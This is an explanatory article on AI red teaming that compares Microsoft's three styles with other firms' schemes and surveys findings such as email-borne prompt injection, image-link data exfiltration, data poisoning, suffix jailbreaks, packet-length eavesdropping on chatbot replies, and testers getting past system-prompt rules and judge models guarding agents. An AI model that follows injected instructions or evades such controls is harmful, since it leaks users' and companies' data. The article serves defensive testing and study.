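# Three styles of AI red teaming: full-stack security testing, adversarial machine-learning research and prompt-injection testing

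## What is AI red teaming, and which parts of an AI product can be attacked?

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model or product, with its owner's permission, to find security failures and harmful behaviour before criminals or customers do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as structured testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with its developers' help.

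Both definitions cover many kinds of work. One tester might look for a password left on a developer's laptop while another hides an instruction in an email, and both would be red teaming the same product. Microsoft's AI red team sorts the work into three styles: full-stack security testing, adversarial machine-learning research and prompt-injection testing.

### From war games to language models

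The "red" in "red teaming" comes from military exercises. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours from there to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union, and then to the US National Security Agency, which used red teams to test classified computer systems in the 1980s.

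People were attacking computer systems to test their security before the practice was called red teaming. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, describes "tiger teams" that attacked both standard commercial systems and systems with extra security controls. Every known team had broken in. Anderson still doubted the value of the exercise, because the results depended heavily on who was on the team, and repairing the flaws that a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team ever did fail, Anderson wrote, the only safe conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown.

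NIST's modern official definition of a *red team* is a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes this from penetration testing, in which experts look for vulnerabilities in a particular computer system. A red team starts from a model of the adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary could use.

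Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. At first it mostly looked for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks, which are altered inputs that make a trained model give a wrong answer. Large language models, which learn from text and produce text, changed the team's work in several ways.

The most obvious change is that testers now look for harmful output as well as breaches. A chatbot that writes hate speech has failed even if nobody has broken into anything. Testers also imitate ordinary users. When Microsoft tested the chat version of its Bing search engine, its team checked what regular users might run into as well as what an attacker could force. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the same harmful text is probably worse when a user stumbles on it than when a user works to extract it.

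AI red teamers also have to repeat their tests. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. To test an image generator for gender bias, Bullwinkel and colleagues sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Results vary much less in traditional red teaming. Microsoft's training page *What is AI red teaming?* says that there the same tool on the same input always gives the same result, though intermittent bugs cause exceptions. Tests also need repeating because developers keep changing the product. A new model, or an edit to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives along with the user's text), can alter behaviour in ways that nobody can predict without running the tests again.

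Repairs also differ. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that a small code change often fixes a conventional vulnerability, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. They note that this problem also exists outside AI. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch either, so the industry blocks known exploits and makes attacks harder to carry out.

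### The layers of an office assistant

A company might give its office staff an AI assistant that can summarise their email, retrieve company documents and send messages on their behalf.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email and answer a supplier's question about delivery dates. The application combines the request with the system prompt. It then fetches the new emails, searches the company's files for the delivery schedule and adds the results to the same input. This fetching step is called retrieval. The model then produces either text for the employee or a request to use a tool, such as the one that sends messages. The application carries out any tool request. The industry calls this kind of assistant an agent because the model chooses actions and the application performs them.

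That one exchange involves many components. Google's *SAIF Map*, a guide to AI security risks, divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. A finer division makes it easier to see where an attacker could start.

| Layer | In the office assistant | What an attack could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Cloud servers, network links, software libraries, developers' machines | An intruder with a developer's password replaces the application's code |
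| Storage | Mailboxes, documents, the search index, chat logs, the file that holds the model | An intruder copies the mail archive, or the model itself |
| Training data | The text from which the model learned, and any company examples used to adapt it | Planted examples (data poisoning) teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input |
| Model | The learned numbers that turn input into output | A user gets past the model's safety training (a jailbreak), or a competitor copies its behaviour by querying it (extraction) |
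| Application | The code that retrieves documents, supplies the system prompt and controls the tools | The assistant opens files that the employee has no right to see |
| Input | The employee's request, and every email and document that reaches the model | An email from a stranger contains instructions, and the model follows them |
| Output | Summaries on the screen, and messages that the assistant sends | A confidential figure leaves the company, or a summary contains a malicious link |

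Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the input layer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. The model therefore has no firm boundary between text it should obey and text it should only read. In direct prompt injection, the person using the assistant types the hostile instructions, while in indirect prompt injection they arrive inside something the assistant reads. The employee in the example has done nothing wrong and may never open the email.

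The damage depends on the other layers. If the assistant can only display a summary, the email might add a misleading sentence or a bad link to it. If the assistant can also search every company file and write to any outside address without asking first, the same email could make it send out the contents of a whole folder. Sinha and colleagues point out that secure components can be vulnerable in combination, and that a system can be secure despite insecure components if the controls around them are good enough. For the office assistant, those controls would be strict limits on which files it can open and a human confirmation before anything leaves the company.

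Testers can test the model alone or the whole application, and Microsoft does both. Tests of the model alone come early, show how people might misuse it and can help developers improve the next version. Tests of the application cover everything built around the model, such as content filters, so they can find failures that tests of the model alone would miss.

In practice, the people who do these kinds of testing have had little contact with each other. Sinha and colleagues charted which stages of an attack appear in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cyber red teams. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But no AI paper reported scanning the target for weaknesses or exploiting its conventional software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, and Microsoft's team is a clear exception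 to this division. Still, a real attacker would target whichever layer of the office assistant was easiest to attack.

### Recording a finding

With so many possible starting points, a note that "the assistant leaked a file" is not much use to the people who must fix it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scheme that Microsoft's team uses for its findings. It has five parts:

- the system, meaning the model or application under test;
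- the actor, the person whom the testers imitate;
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, which are the stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage and the exact steps needed to reproduce it;
- the weakness that made the attack possible;
- the impact, or what happens as a result.

Their own example resembles the office assistant. A scammer sends an email with hidden instructions, and an assistant that summarises email shows the reader a malicious link. The system is the assistant, the actor is the scammer, and the technique is indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). The weakness is that language models often have trouble distinguishing system-level instructions from user data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

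The actor need not be hostile. Suppose an employee asks for background on a project and the assistant includes a colleague's medical note, because the search index ignores the permissions on the original files. The technique here is an ordinary question, and the weakness is in the application and its storage, not the model. Recording both cases in the same form makes it harder to send them to the same team with a request to "improve the model".

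Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with impact, even though it comes last in the record. Testers first work out how the product could harm someone, given its abilities and where people use it, and then look for ways to cause that harm. Once the red team has identified the risk, its job is done and the product team develops the remedy.

Where possible, Microsoft's testers label tactics and techniques with entries from two public catalogues run by the American non-profit MITRE. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, describe the first, ATT&CK, as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that real adversaries use against computer systems. The second, ATLAS, is the counterpart for AI systems, with entries from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups (MITRE, 2023). In the 2026.07 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020),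 14 of the 16 tactics have an equivalent in ATT&CK. The exceptions are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it. Security teams therefore already know most stages of an attack on an AI product, though the techniques within them may be new. ATLAS changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project and a move to monthly releases.

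### Attack success rate

A finding shows that something can go wrong. Testers measure how often it does with the attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of tries. The rate depends on what counts as a try. Suppose a team has ten test cases, each with its own harmful goal, and attempts each one ten times. If five attempts succeed, each on a different case, the team can correctly report a success rate of either 5% of attempts or 50% of test cases.

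Confusing the two can produce misleading comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The experimenters had generated 392 responses to each harmful request with the first method and scored the most promising one, but had generated only one response with the second, so the figures can't show which method is better.

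The effect of repetition is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, and p is the same for all of them, the chance that every one fails is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2%, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and slightly more than an even chance in 35. In 100 attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. For an attacker who can send the office assistant a hundred emails for almost nothing, that cumulative chance matters much more than the 2% chance for each email.

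Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. CAISI tested agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in October 2024, with five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. With p = 57% and k = 25, the formula gives a chance of less than one in a billion that all 25 attempts fail, and so a success rate of almost 100%.

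The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed in difficulty. If the agent almost never carries out a particular task, 25 attempts at it will mostly fail. Suppose that two of 100 test cases always succeed and the other 98 never do. The average chance of success is 2%, and after 100 attempts at each case, the share of cases with at least one success is still 2%, while the formula gives 87%. In general, when the chance of success varies between cases, putting the average into the formula overstates how many cases will succeed at least once.

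Attackers can, however, raise their chance of success by learning from failed attempts, which can show what the model refuses and what to avoid next time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against the same Claude model on one set of tasks, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Using 11% in the formula would therefore have understated the risk from a determined attacker who could develop new attacks.

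Successes also come in clusters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a later public competition with more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and describes families of attacks that often worked across several models and situations. Once one of these has worked, trying it elsewhere is more likely to succeed than trying a new idea. If the developer edits the system prompt partway through a series of tests, p may change again, so the attempts before and after the edit should be counted separately.

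## Who divided the practice into three styles, and how firm is the division?

The three styles come from Microsoft's AI red team, and the team's history partly explains them. In a column for SC Media, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar recalls founding the team in 2018, although CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which draws on an interview with him, dates the launch to 2019. Very few people did this work at the time.

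In those years the team imitated hostile states and other well-resourced attackers. It tested machine-learning systems for the traditional concerns of computer security, which are confidentiality (whether data stays secret), integrity (whether anyone can tamper with it) and availability (whether the system keeps running). Then OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that the team's attacks on earlier models did not work on large language models, so the team had to rebuild its tools and rethink its job. It also began imitating what Siva Kumar calls "a teenager with a potty mouth". The team has since taken on a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in bioweapons.

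Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024. According to Siva Kumar's column, these included every flagship version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and every release of Phi, its family of small language models. The team has also begun to seek help outside the company. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents an External Red Team Alliance through which Microsoft works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts.

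Full-stack testing and adversarial machine learning roughly match what the team did before language models, and prompt-injection testing began with those models. The three names probably come from this history more than from any theory of how to classify tests.

### The slide and the training module

Pete Bryan, a leader of the team, presented the division in 2024 at BruCON, a security conference in Belgium. In *AIRT Wrapped*, a slide headed "Three Flavors of AI Red Teaming" lists a focus and a set of skills for each style. Full-stack work covers the entire AI stack and uses traditional security skills. Adversarial machine learning uses the methods of that research field and focuses on the application, its inputs and its outputs. Prompt injection also focuses on inputs and outputs, but calls for "a broad skillset to cause failures". Bryan labels it "RAI centric", where RAI stands for responsible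 AI, the industry's term for work on harms such as biased, hateful or distressing output.

Microsoft teaches the same three styles to developers in *Introduction to AI security testing*, a beginners' module on its Learn website. In the unit *The three categories of AI red teaming*, Microsoft attributes the division to its experience testing language models and the applications it builds on them.

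The unit's description of full-stack testing matches the slide's and only adds detail. According to the unit, the work runs from the developers' machines to the hosting infrastructure, and testers look for weaknesses in data pipelines, the interfaces between programs and the way the company has configured the product.

The unit and Bryan's talk disagree about prompt injection. In the unit, Microsoft describes it as a way to make a model leak sensitive data or spread misinformation, and gives the example of people who got Bing Chat to reveal its own instructions just by questioning it. Such leaks are security failures, and elsewhere in the module Microsoft lists prompt injection among the "new classes of security vulnerabilities". Bryan's talk doesn't confine it to responsible AI (RAI) either. In the attack that Bryan calls the team's favourite, an email contains a hidden instruction. An assistant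 that reads the email searches the victim's mailbox for news of a merger, and the victim's reply unwittingly signals the answer to the attacker. The label "RAI centric" may only describe what the team most often used prompts to look for.

Bryan's text and the unit also differ on adversarial machine learning. The text places it on the application, while the unit defines it as the study of attacks on models, such as small changes to road signs that fool a self-driving car. In what appears to be a revised version of the module, Microsoft says more definitely that this style targets "the model itself".

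The two descriptions are partly compatible. Outsiders usually can't access the model directly, so to evade or copy a hosted classifier they would send inputs through the application and study the outputs. But the revised module also puts data poisoning in this style, and a poisoner changes the training data and may never open the application. The module's description therefore fits the research field better.

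Microsoft's own testers don't seem to treat the division as fixed. Bryan co-wrote Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper, which came out in January 2025, only months after the talk. It never uses the three flavors, and sorts the impact of attacks into security and safety. *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, a course that Microsoft runs at the Black Hat security conference, uses three "pillars": traditional software vulnerabilities, AI-specific vulnerabilities and responsible-AI vulnerabilities. In the BruCON talk itself, another of Bryan's slides sorts impacts into model security, application security and responsible AI. So members of one team have sorted much the same work in at least four ways, apparently to suit the occasion.

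### How others divide the work

Other organisations mostly share one of Microsoft's boundaries, the one between conventional security testing and attacks specific to AI. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, treats them as separate strategies. Its *AI security testing* covers attacks specific to AI and leaves conventional testing to existing guides. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) describes a dedicated AI red team at Google working beside an older team that imitates conventional hackers.

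Google still had both teams in March 2026, when *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) explained how they work together. The traditional team might first break into an internal system so that the AI specialists can then attack a model's training pipeline. Microsoft also keeps its security red team and its AI red team in separate organisations, Bryan told CSO Online, although they work together more and more closely.

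The boundary between adversarial machine learning and prompt injection has much less support. Google's AI red team handles both. Fabian and Crisp list six kinds of attack for it to simulate, including prompt attacks, data poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples (the inputs in evasion attacks). *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a set of slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, puts indirect prompt injection and adversarial examples under one heading, "Untrusted input", because in both cases an attacker creates an input that makes the model respond unexpectedly.

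Two security firms also group adversarial machine-learning attacks with prompt injection. Sam (2024), in *Three Distinct Categories Of AI Red Teaming*, an article for the AI security company HiddenLayer, puts evasion, model theft through queries, prompt injection and jailbreaks into a single category of attacks on deployed AI. Thompson, in *Evolving red teaming for AI environments*, announces a testing service from X-Force Red, the IBM team that clients hire to attack their systems. Thompson lists prompt injection, poisoning, extraction and evasion together as risks, then divides the testing by component: the application, the platform, the pipeline that produces the model, and the model. The testing is this broad because applications, platforms and training environments often have access to a company's most valuable data, and Thompson thinks they get too little attention.

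Google's definitions split Microsoft's third style in two. Fabian and Crisp reserve "red teaming" for an end-to-end simulation in which the team plays a particular attacker with a particular goal. They use "adversarial testing" for narrower work, such as searching for prompts that produce undesirable results, and expect a product's engineers to do an adequate amount of it themselves. By these definitions, a tester who hides instructions in an email to steal documents would be red teaming, while one who tries a few hundred prompts to see whether a chatbot produces racist jokes would be doing adversarial testing. Both would fit under "prompt injection" on Bryan's slide.

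Brunner and colleagues also match the kinds of work to what a company is building. For machine-learning APIs, through which other software calls a model, a classic red team may be enough. A company developing a model needs that team to test the infrastructure and supply chain, and it also needs adversarial testing of the model and research to anticipate new threats. A product with a model built into it needs the full combination.

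| Division | What it separates | What it merges |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's three styles (Bryan) | The whole stack; adversarial machine learning; prompt injection | Theft of data through prompts, and harmful output |
| HiddenLayer (Sam) | Attacks on deployed AI; tests for dangerous capabilities; theft of leading models | Adversarial machine learning and prompt injection |
| IBM X-Force Red (Thompson) | Application; platform; model pipeline; model | The model's safety and its security |
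| OWASP | Conventional security testing; checks of the model's performance; AI security testing | Adversarial machine learning and prompt injection |
| Google (Brunner and colleagues) | Classic red team; machine-learning red team; adversarial testing | Prompt injection and other attacks on models |

Two entries in the table do not clearly fit any of Microsoft's styles. OWASP's performance checks run a model on a test set that represents its intended behaviour, to detect whether poisoning has permanently changed the model. The checks don't simulate an attack, so they could reasonably be left out of red teaming altogether.

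Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to leave out. Sam says their purpose is to find out how much a model would increase someone's ability to do serious harm, beyond what the internet and textbooks already allow. Bryan said in his talk that Microsoft's team had tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But a tester who gets a useful answer to a plain question about a pathogen hasn't injected anything, so the only reason to classify the finding as prompt injection would be that the tester typed a prompt.

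### Three names, three criteria

Microsoft's names for the three styles are based on different criteria, and a classification works best when it uses only one. "Full stack" describes scope, meaning the parts of the product that testers examine. "Adversarial machine learning" is a research field with its own methods, and "prompt injection" is a single attack technique. One test can therefore involve all three.

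The suffix attack, which Bryan includes in a list of techniques, can involve all three styles. The attacker adds a string of characters to a request to get the model past its safety training. If a tester finds the string with an optimisation program and the model's internals, the method belongs to adversarial machine learning, but the string still reaches the model as part of a prompt. If the tester is trying to make the application run code on a company server, the test also examines the stack.

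The quiz in the revised training module does not allow for such cases. In it, Microsoft describes a tester who crafts prompts to bypass a system's safety instructions, and asks whether this is adversarial machine learning or prompt injection. Microsoft presumably expects the answer to be prompt injection, but does not specify how the tester found the prompts. The two styles also overlap in OWASP's guidance on testing for prompt injection. OWASP advises testers to vary the wording, encoding or format of an attack to get it past filters, and notes that this is in essence an evasion test of the filters.

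The three styles differ in the skills they require, which Bryan's slide lists on the second line of each entry. Scope alone can't separate them, because the model and its inputs are parts of the stack, so full-stack testing would contain the other two. The revised version of *Introduction to AI security testing* moves towards a division by skills, since its learning objectives include identifying the three categories "and the skills each requires". The division is best read as describing who should do the work.

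Suppose the company with the office assistant also trains its model on past emails. A security engineer could check who can write to the folder that holds those emails. A machine-learning researcher could measure how many planted emails it would take to create a backdoor in the model. Both would be investigating data poisoning, though neither could easily do the other's job.

This reading is weakest for prompt injection, where the required skills are hard to define. Fabian and Rosenblatt note that many of these attacks don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics, and compare attacks on AI to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access. Bryan's "broad skillset" could include a security engineer's knowledge of how the application handles tools, a linguist's knowledge of a language that the model's safety training barely covered, or just patience. The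 lines between the jobs may also fade. Bryan told CSO Online that agents combine the risks of ordinary software and AI, and expects that "AI red teaming" will eventually just be red teaming.

Until then, the division is useful for planning and questioning a test. A company that hires testers can ask which of the three kinds of expertise they brought and what they did not test. OWASP similarly advises people testing agents to decide in advance which layers they will cover, and to report any category of threat they did not test as a finding. Having three names also keeps people from mistaking the most fashionable style for the whole practice. According to the abstract for *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 BlueHat India talk about the Microsoft team's work, prompt injection "gets all the attention" while traditional security failures still come first.

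The styles are much less useful for sorting or counting what testers find. One operation can start with a prompt and end on a server, so two careful people could file it under different styles and get different counts. Microsoft's five-part record avoids this problem because it lists the technique, the weakness and the impact separately.

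## What does full-stack security testing examine, and what does it find?

Full-stack security testers treat an AI product as a collection of computers, programs and accounts, and look for what an intruder could do with them. The work differs from testing a banking website mainly because outsiders can influence the text that one component, the model, produces, and other components may act on that text.

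A WhatsApp feature that summarises messages is a well-documented example. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. But summarising them takes a lot of computing, so the feature has to send them to Meta's servers. Meta therefore runs the model in trusted execution environments, which use the processor's hardware to isolate a program even from the company that operates the machine. In 2025 two security firms working for Meta, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, looked for ways to break that isolation.

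### The order of a test

Testers and client first agree on the scope, which covers the systems, accounts and data the testers may touch and the harms that matter most. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), Trail of Bits' report on the feature, sets out the project's goals, targets and coverage before any findings. It also divides the system into components, groups those that trust each other equally into "trust zones", and describes who might attack and how.

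The client also decides how much the testers can see. Meta gave NCC Group (2025) its source code, access to development versions of the service and a chat group where staff answered questions. The consultants mostly read code and did some testing on running systems. Testers without source code have to infer how a product works from its behaviour, so they will probably find less in the same time.

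The skills needed for testing depend on the product. For WhatsApp, NCC Group used its cryptography, hardware and AI teams for 115 person-days in total, according to CyberInsider. Testing an ordinary AI office assistant would require less. A tester who can read code, test web applications and understand cloud accounts could cover most of it, given several test accounts with different permissions.

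The testers then map the components and the identities they run under. An identity is the account, a person's or a program's, that a component uses to prove who it is. An employee might sign in to the office assistant under her own name while the search program behind it reads files through an account that can open everything. The map also needs to include parts of the system the owner no longer thinks about. When an attacker broke into the AI company NEAR AI in November 2026, one of the systems they reached was behind a chat feature the company had already deprecated, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026).

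With the map in hand, testers work through the parts of the stack.

| What testers check | What they want to know | A failure in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Does any library or tool have a publicly known flaw? | An old file converter lets a malicious attachment run code |
| Interfaces | Does every entry point check who is calling and what that caller may do? | An ordinary employee can use a function meant for administrators |
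| Permissions | Does each account have only the access it needs? | The search program will open the payroll folder for anyone |
| Secrets | Where are the passwords and keys, and which programs can read them? | The key to the mail server appears in a log file |
| Data stores | Who can read from each store, and who can write to it? | A stranger can add text to the search index by sending an email |
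| Network routes | What can each component contact, and what can someone watching the traffic learn? | The server that runs the assistant can send data to any address on the internet |

Before testers can call a suspicious setting a finding, they have to show what an attacker could gain from it, preferably on a test system and without doing damage. They then grade its severity. Trail of Bits graded eight of its 28 WhatsApp findings as high severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational. One of the high-severity findings concerned remote attestation, in which a server proves to a phone that it is running approved software. Nothing guaranteed that a proof was recent, so an old one might have passed for a current one. One of the low-severity findings was that the user's own device could log sensitive data.

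Adding up such findings is not very informative. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 49 vulnerabilities across the two audits, but that total includes the 12 informational items, and two firms that study the same system may report the same flaw.

After the client fixes the problems, the testers check the fixes. Both firms did this for WhatsApp, and CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta addressed all of Trail of Bits' findings before release. A good retest repeats the original attack and also looks for the same mistake elsewhere.

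### An outdated video tool

One of the Microsoft AI red team's case studies describes a conventional security flaw in a product that used generative AI to process video. The product relied on an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a free tool for reading and converting video files.

The old version made the product vulnerable to server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests to destinations of their choice. This is dangerous because a company database might reject every connection from the internet but accept connections from the company's own servers without a password. An outsider who controls one of those servers' requests could then use that server to get data from the database.

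Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how the testers acted as a hostile user. They scanned the services behind the application, uploaded a video file made for the test and checked the response for details of internal resources. An attacker could have used the flaw to reach those resources and gain higher privileges. The product's model played no part in the flaw. The paper lists three techniques for this case, all from MITRE's ATT&CK, while the entries in its other four case studies come from ATLAS.

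To fix the problem, the product's developers updated FFmpeg to a secure version and moved it into an isolated environment that couldn't reach network resources. The update removed a known flaw. Isolation also helps against undiscovered flaws, because an attacker who took over the video tool couldn't use it to reach other systems.

Isolation can also fail. In October 2026 the security researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed a Linux flaw that let a program break out of a virtual machine and take control of the computer hosting it. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, Yibelo had left off a layer of protection that companies are meant to use, and Amazon said its own cloud services were unaffected. Companies that ran their own affected hosts still had to patch them. Testers should therefore check the isolating software as they would any other dependency.

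### What packet lengths reveal

Bullwinkel and colleagues list other ordinary weaknesses that testers should look for, such as poor error handling, passwords left in source code and insecure encryption of network packets. To illustrate the last, they cite a study from outside Microsoft, *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024), which showed that an eavesdropper could often reconstruct a chatbot's encrypted replies from the lengths of the packets.

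A language model generates its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many chatbots sent each token to the user as soon as the model had produced it, so that the text appeared to type itself. Encryption hid the content of each message but not its size, because in the usual schemes

encrypted size = original size + a constant.

An eavesdropper could subtract the constant and learn how many characters each token had. Some services sent the whole reply so far with every new token, so the eavesdropper could get the same number by subtracting the size of one message from the size of the next. For the sentence "I have an itchy rash", ignoring spaces, the eavesdropper would learn the lengths 1, 4, 2, 5, 4.

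The sequence of token lengths alone leaves too many possibilities. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "She has a" and mentions a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes almost 800,000 possible sentences. To narrow down the possibilities, the team trained two language models. One predicted the opening of a reply from its token lengths, and the other predicted each later part from its token lengths and the text already predicted. The team also trained both models on sample replies from the target chatbot, because chatbots phrase their replies in recognisable ways.

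The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and identified the topic of 55%. Weiss and colleagues examined 16 services and found 11 vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude.

Safety training would not fix this, since even a perfectly behaved model uses words of different lengths. The application can fix it by adding a random amount of padding to each message, as the network company Cloudflare did in response, or by sending several tokens at once.

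Later work found that these remedies reduce the leak but don't eliminate it. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried only to recognise the topic of a conversation, but used the timing of packets as well as their sizes. They asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 different wordings and repeating each one many times, and also sent them 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of traffic apart.

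A real eavesdropper would have a harder task, because almost all traffic would be about something else. If there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 100 false alarms for each real case. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that even at this ratio, an eavesdropper could pick out 5% to 20% of the target conversations on 17 of the models with no false alarms. They extrapolated this from much smaller test sets and advise caution in interpreting it.

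OpenAI and Microsoft added padding after hearing of the results. On one model, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect detection. McDonald and Bar Or thought this was probably enough to remove the practical risk from current techniques, though the drop looks small. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but one OpenAI model barely benefited, and they could not explain why. Mixing in dummy packets helped somewhat but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

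Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, extended the method to teams of agents. Their classifier used only encrypted traffic to identify which of ten kinds of task a team was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy. They ran small open models on their own server, and their eavesdropper knew the list of possible tasks in advance, so accuracy against a commercial service would probably be lower. Even so, encrypted traffic can reveal what a company's agents are doing as well as what its employees ask.

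### NVIDIA's findings in applications

NVIDIA's AI red team has twice published the flaws it finds most often. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, from October 2025, describes three that recur in applications the team tests before release.

One risk is running code that a model has written. Developers often let a model write a few lines of code to draw a chart or do a calculation, which the application then runs. Anyone who can influence the model's output through prompt injection may be able to run code on the company's server. NVIDIA prefers that applications don't run the model's code at all. Instead, the application identifies the intended action from the model's output and matches it to a fixed list of permitted functions. If a product needs to run new code, it should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the code can't reach the rest of the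 system.

The second flaw is incorrect permissions on the store from which the application retrieves documents. NVIDIA's testers commonly saw users get answers from documents they had no right to open. Sometimes the permissions on the original files were already wrong. In other cases the application had copied the files using an account that could read everything, without preserving their access restrictions. Permissions can also go out of date, so an employee who lost access to a folder this morning can still query its contents this afternoon. The remedy is to check early in the design how the application passes on each user's rights.

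Too many people may also be able to write to the store, which allows indirect prompt injection. NVIDIA acknowledges that this is hard to fix, because an assistant that summarises the day's email has to read email from strangers. It suggests partial measures, such as keeping external email in a separate source, letting users limit a search to their own organisation's documents, and tightly controlling authoritative documents on subjects like staff policy.

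The third flaw is in how the application displays the model's output. To show an image, a browser sends a request to the image's address. An attacker who can influence the output can have the model include an image whose address points to the attacker's server and contains text from the conversation. When the browser requests the image, it sends that text to the attacker without the user clicking anything. A link works the same way once someone clicks it. To prevent this, the application can load images only from approved sites, show users the full address before they follow a link, or strip such content from the output. The researcher Johann Rehberger publicised the problem in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's team was still finding it more than two years later.

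### NVIDIA's findings in agents

The team's July 2026 follow-up, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, is based on six months of testing agents, from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. The most common failure was missing access control. Several agents held an individual employee's credentials but would respond to anyone on the company's internal network, so colleagues could use them to do things only that employee was allowed to do. NVIDIA recommends that each agent respond only to named users and have no more permissions than the person giving it instructions.

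Many agents also had tools that could run arbitrary code, usually because one general command-line tool saves developers from building a separate tool for every task. NVIDIA calls this the most serious risk in any agent that an attacker can reach. A list of approved commands gives limited protection because coding agents have to install software packages and run tests, and both can execute whatever code the package or test contains. Even an agent that can only write files may be able to change a settings file that another program later executes. The remedies are to leave out command-line tools where possible, have the operating system block writes outside a folder from which nothing runs, and sandbox any remaining code execution.

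An agent with open outbound networking can send stolen data to any address on the internet and can open a connection through which an attacker controls its machine directly. Where the network blocked such connections, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through conversation with the agent, which was slower and less reliable. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outbound connections by default and allowing only the addresses that the agent's job requires. The block should be somewhere the agent can't change it.

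Finally, the testers found passwords and access keys in plain text where agents could read them. Developers often pass keys to a program through its environment, a set of values that the operating system holds for it. NVIDIA considers that reasonable when only the company's own code runs there, but an agent that can run commands can read the keys. Blocking network access didn't solve this, because the testers could often get the agent to show them the keys in the chat window. The remedy is to keep keys in a separate secrets manager that the agent can't read and give each task a short-lived key with narrow permissions.

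The developers of these agents had usually tried to prevent misuse by telling the model in its system prompt to avoid dangerous actions, and some had added a second model to judge what the first was doing. NVIDIA's testers routinely got past both. The team concluded that the important controls have to be outside the model, in software that applies a fixed rule. For example, a firewall that blocks an address will block it no matter how someone words the request.

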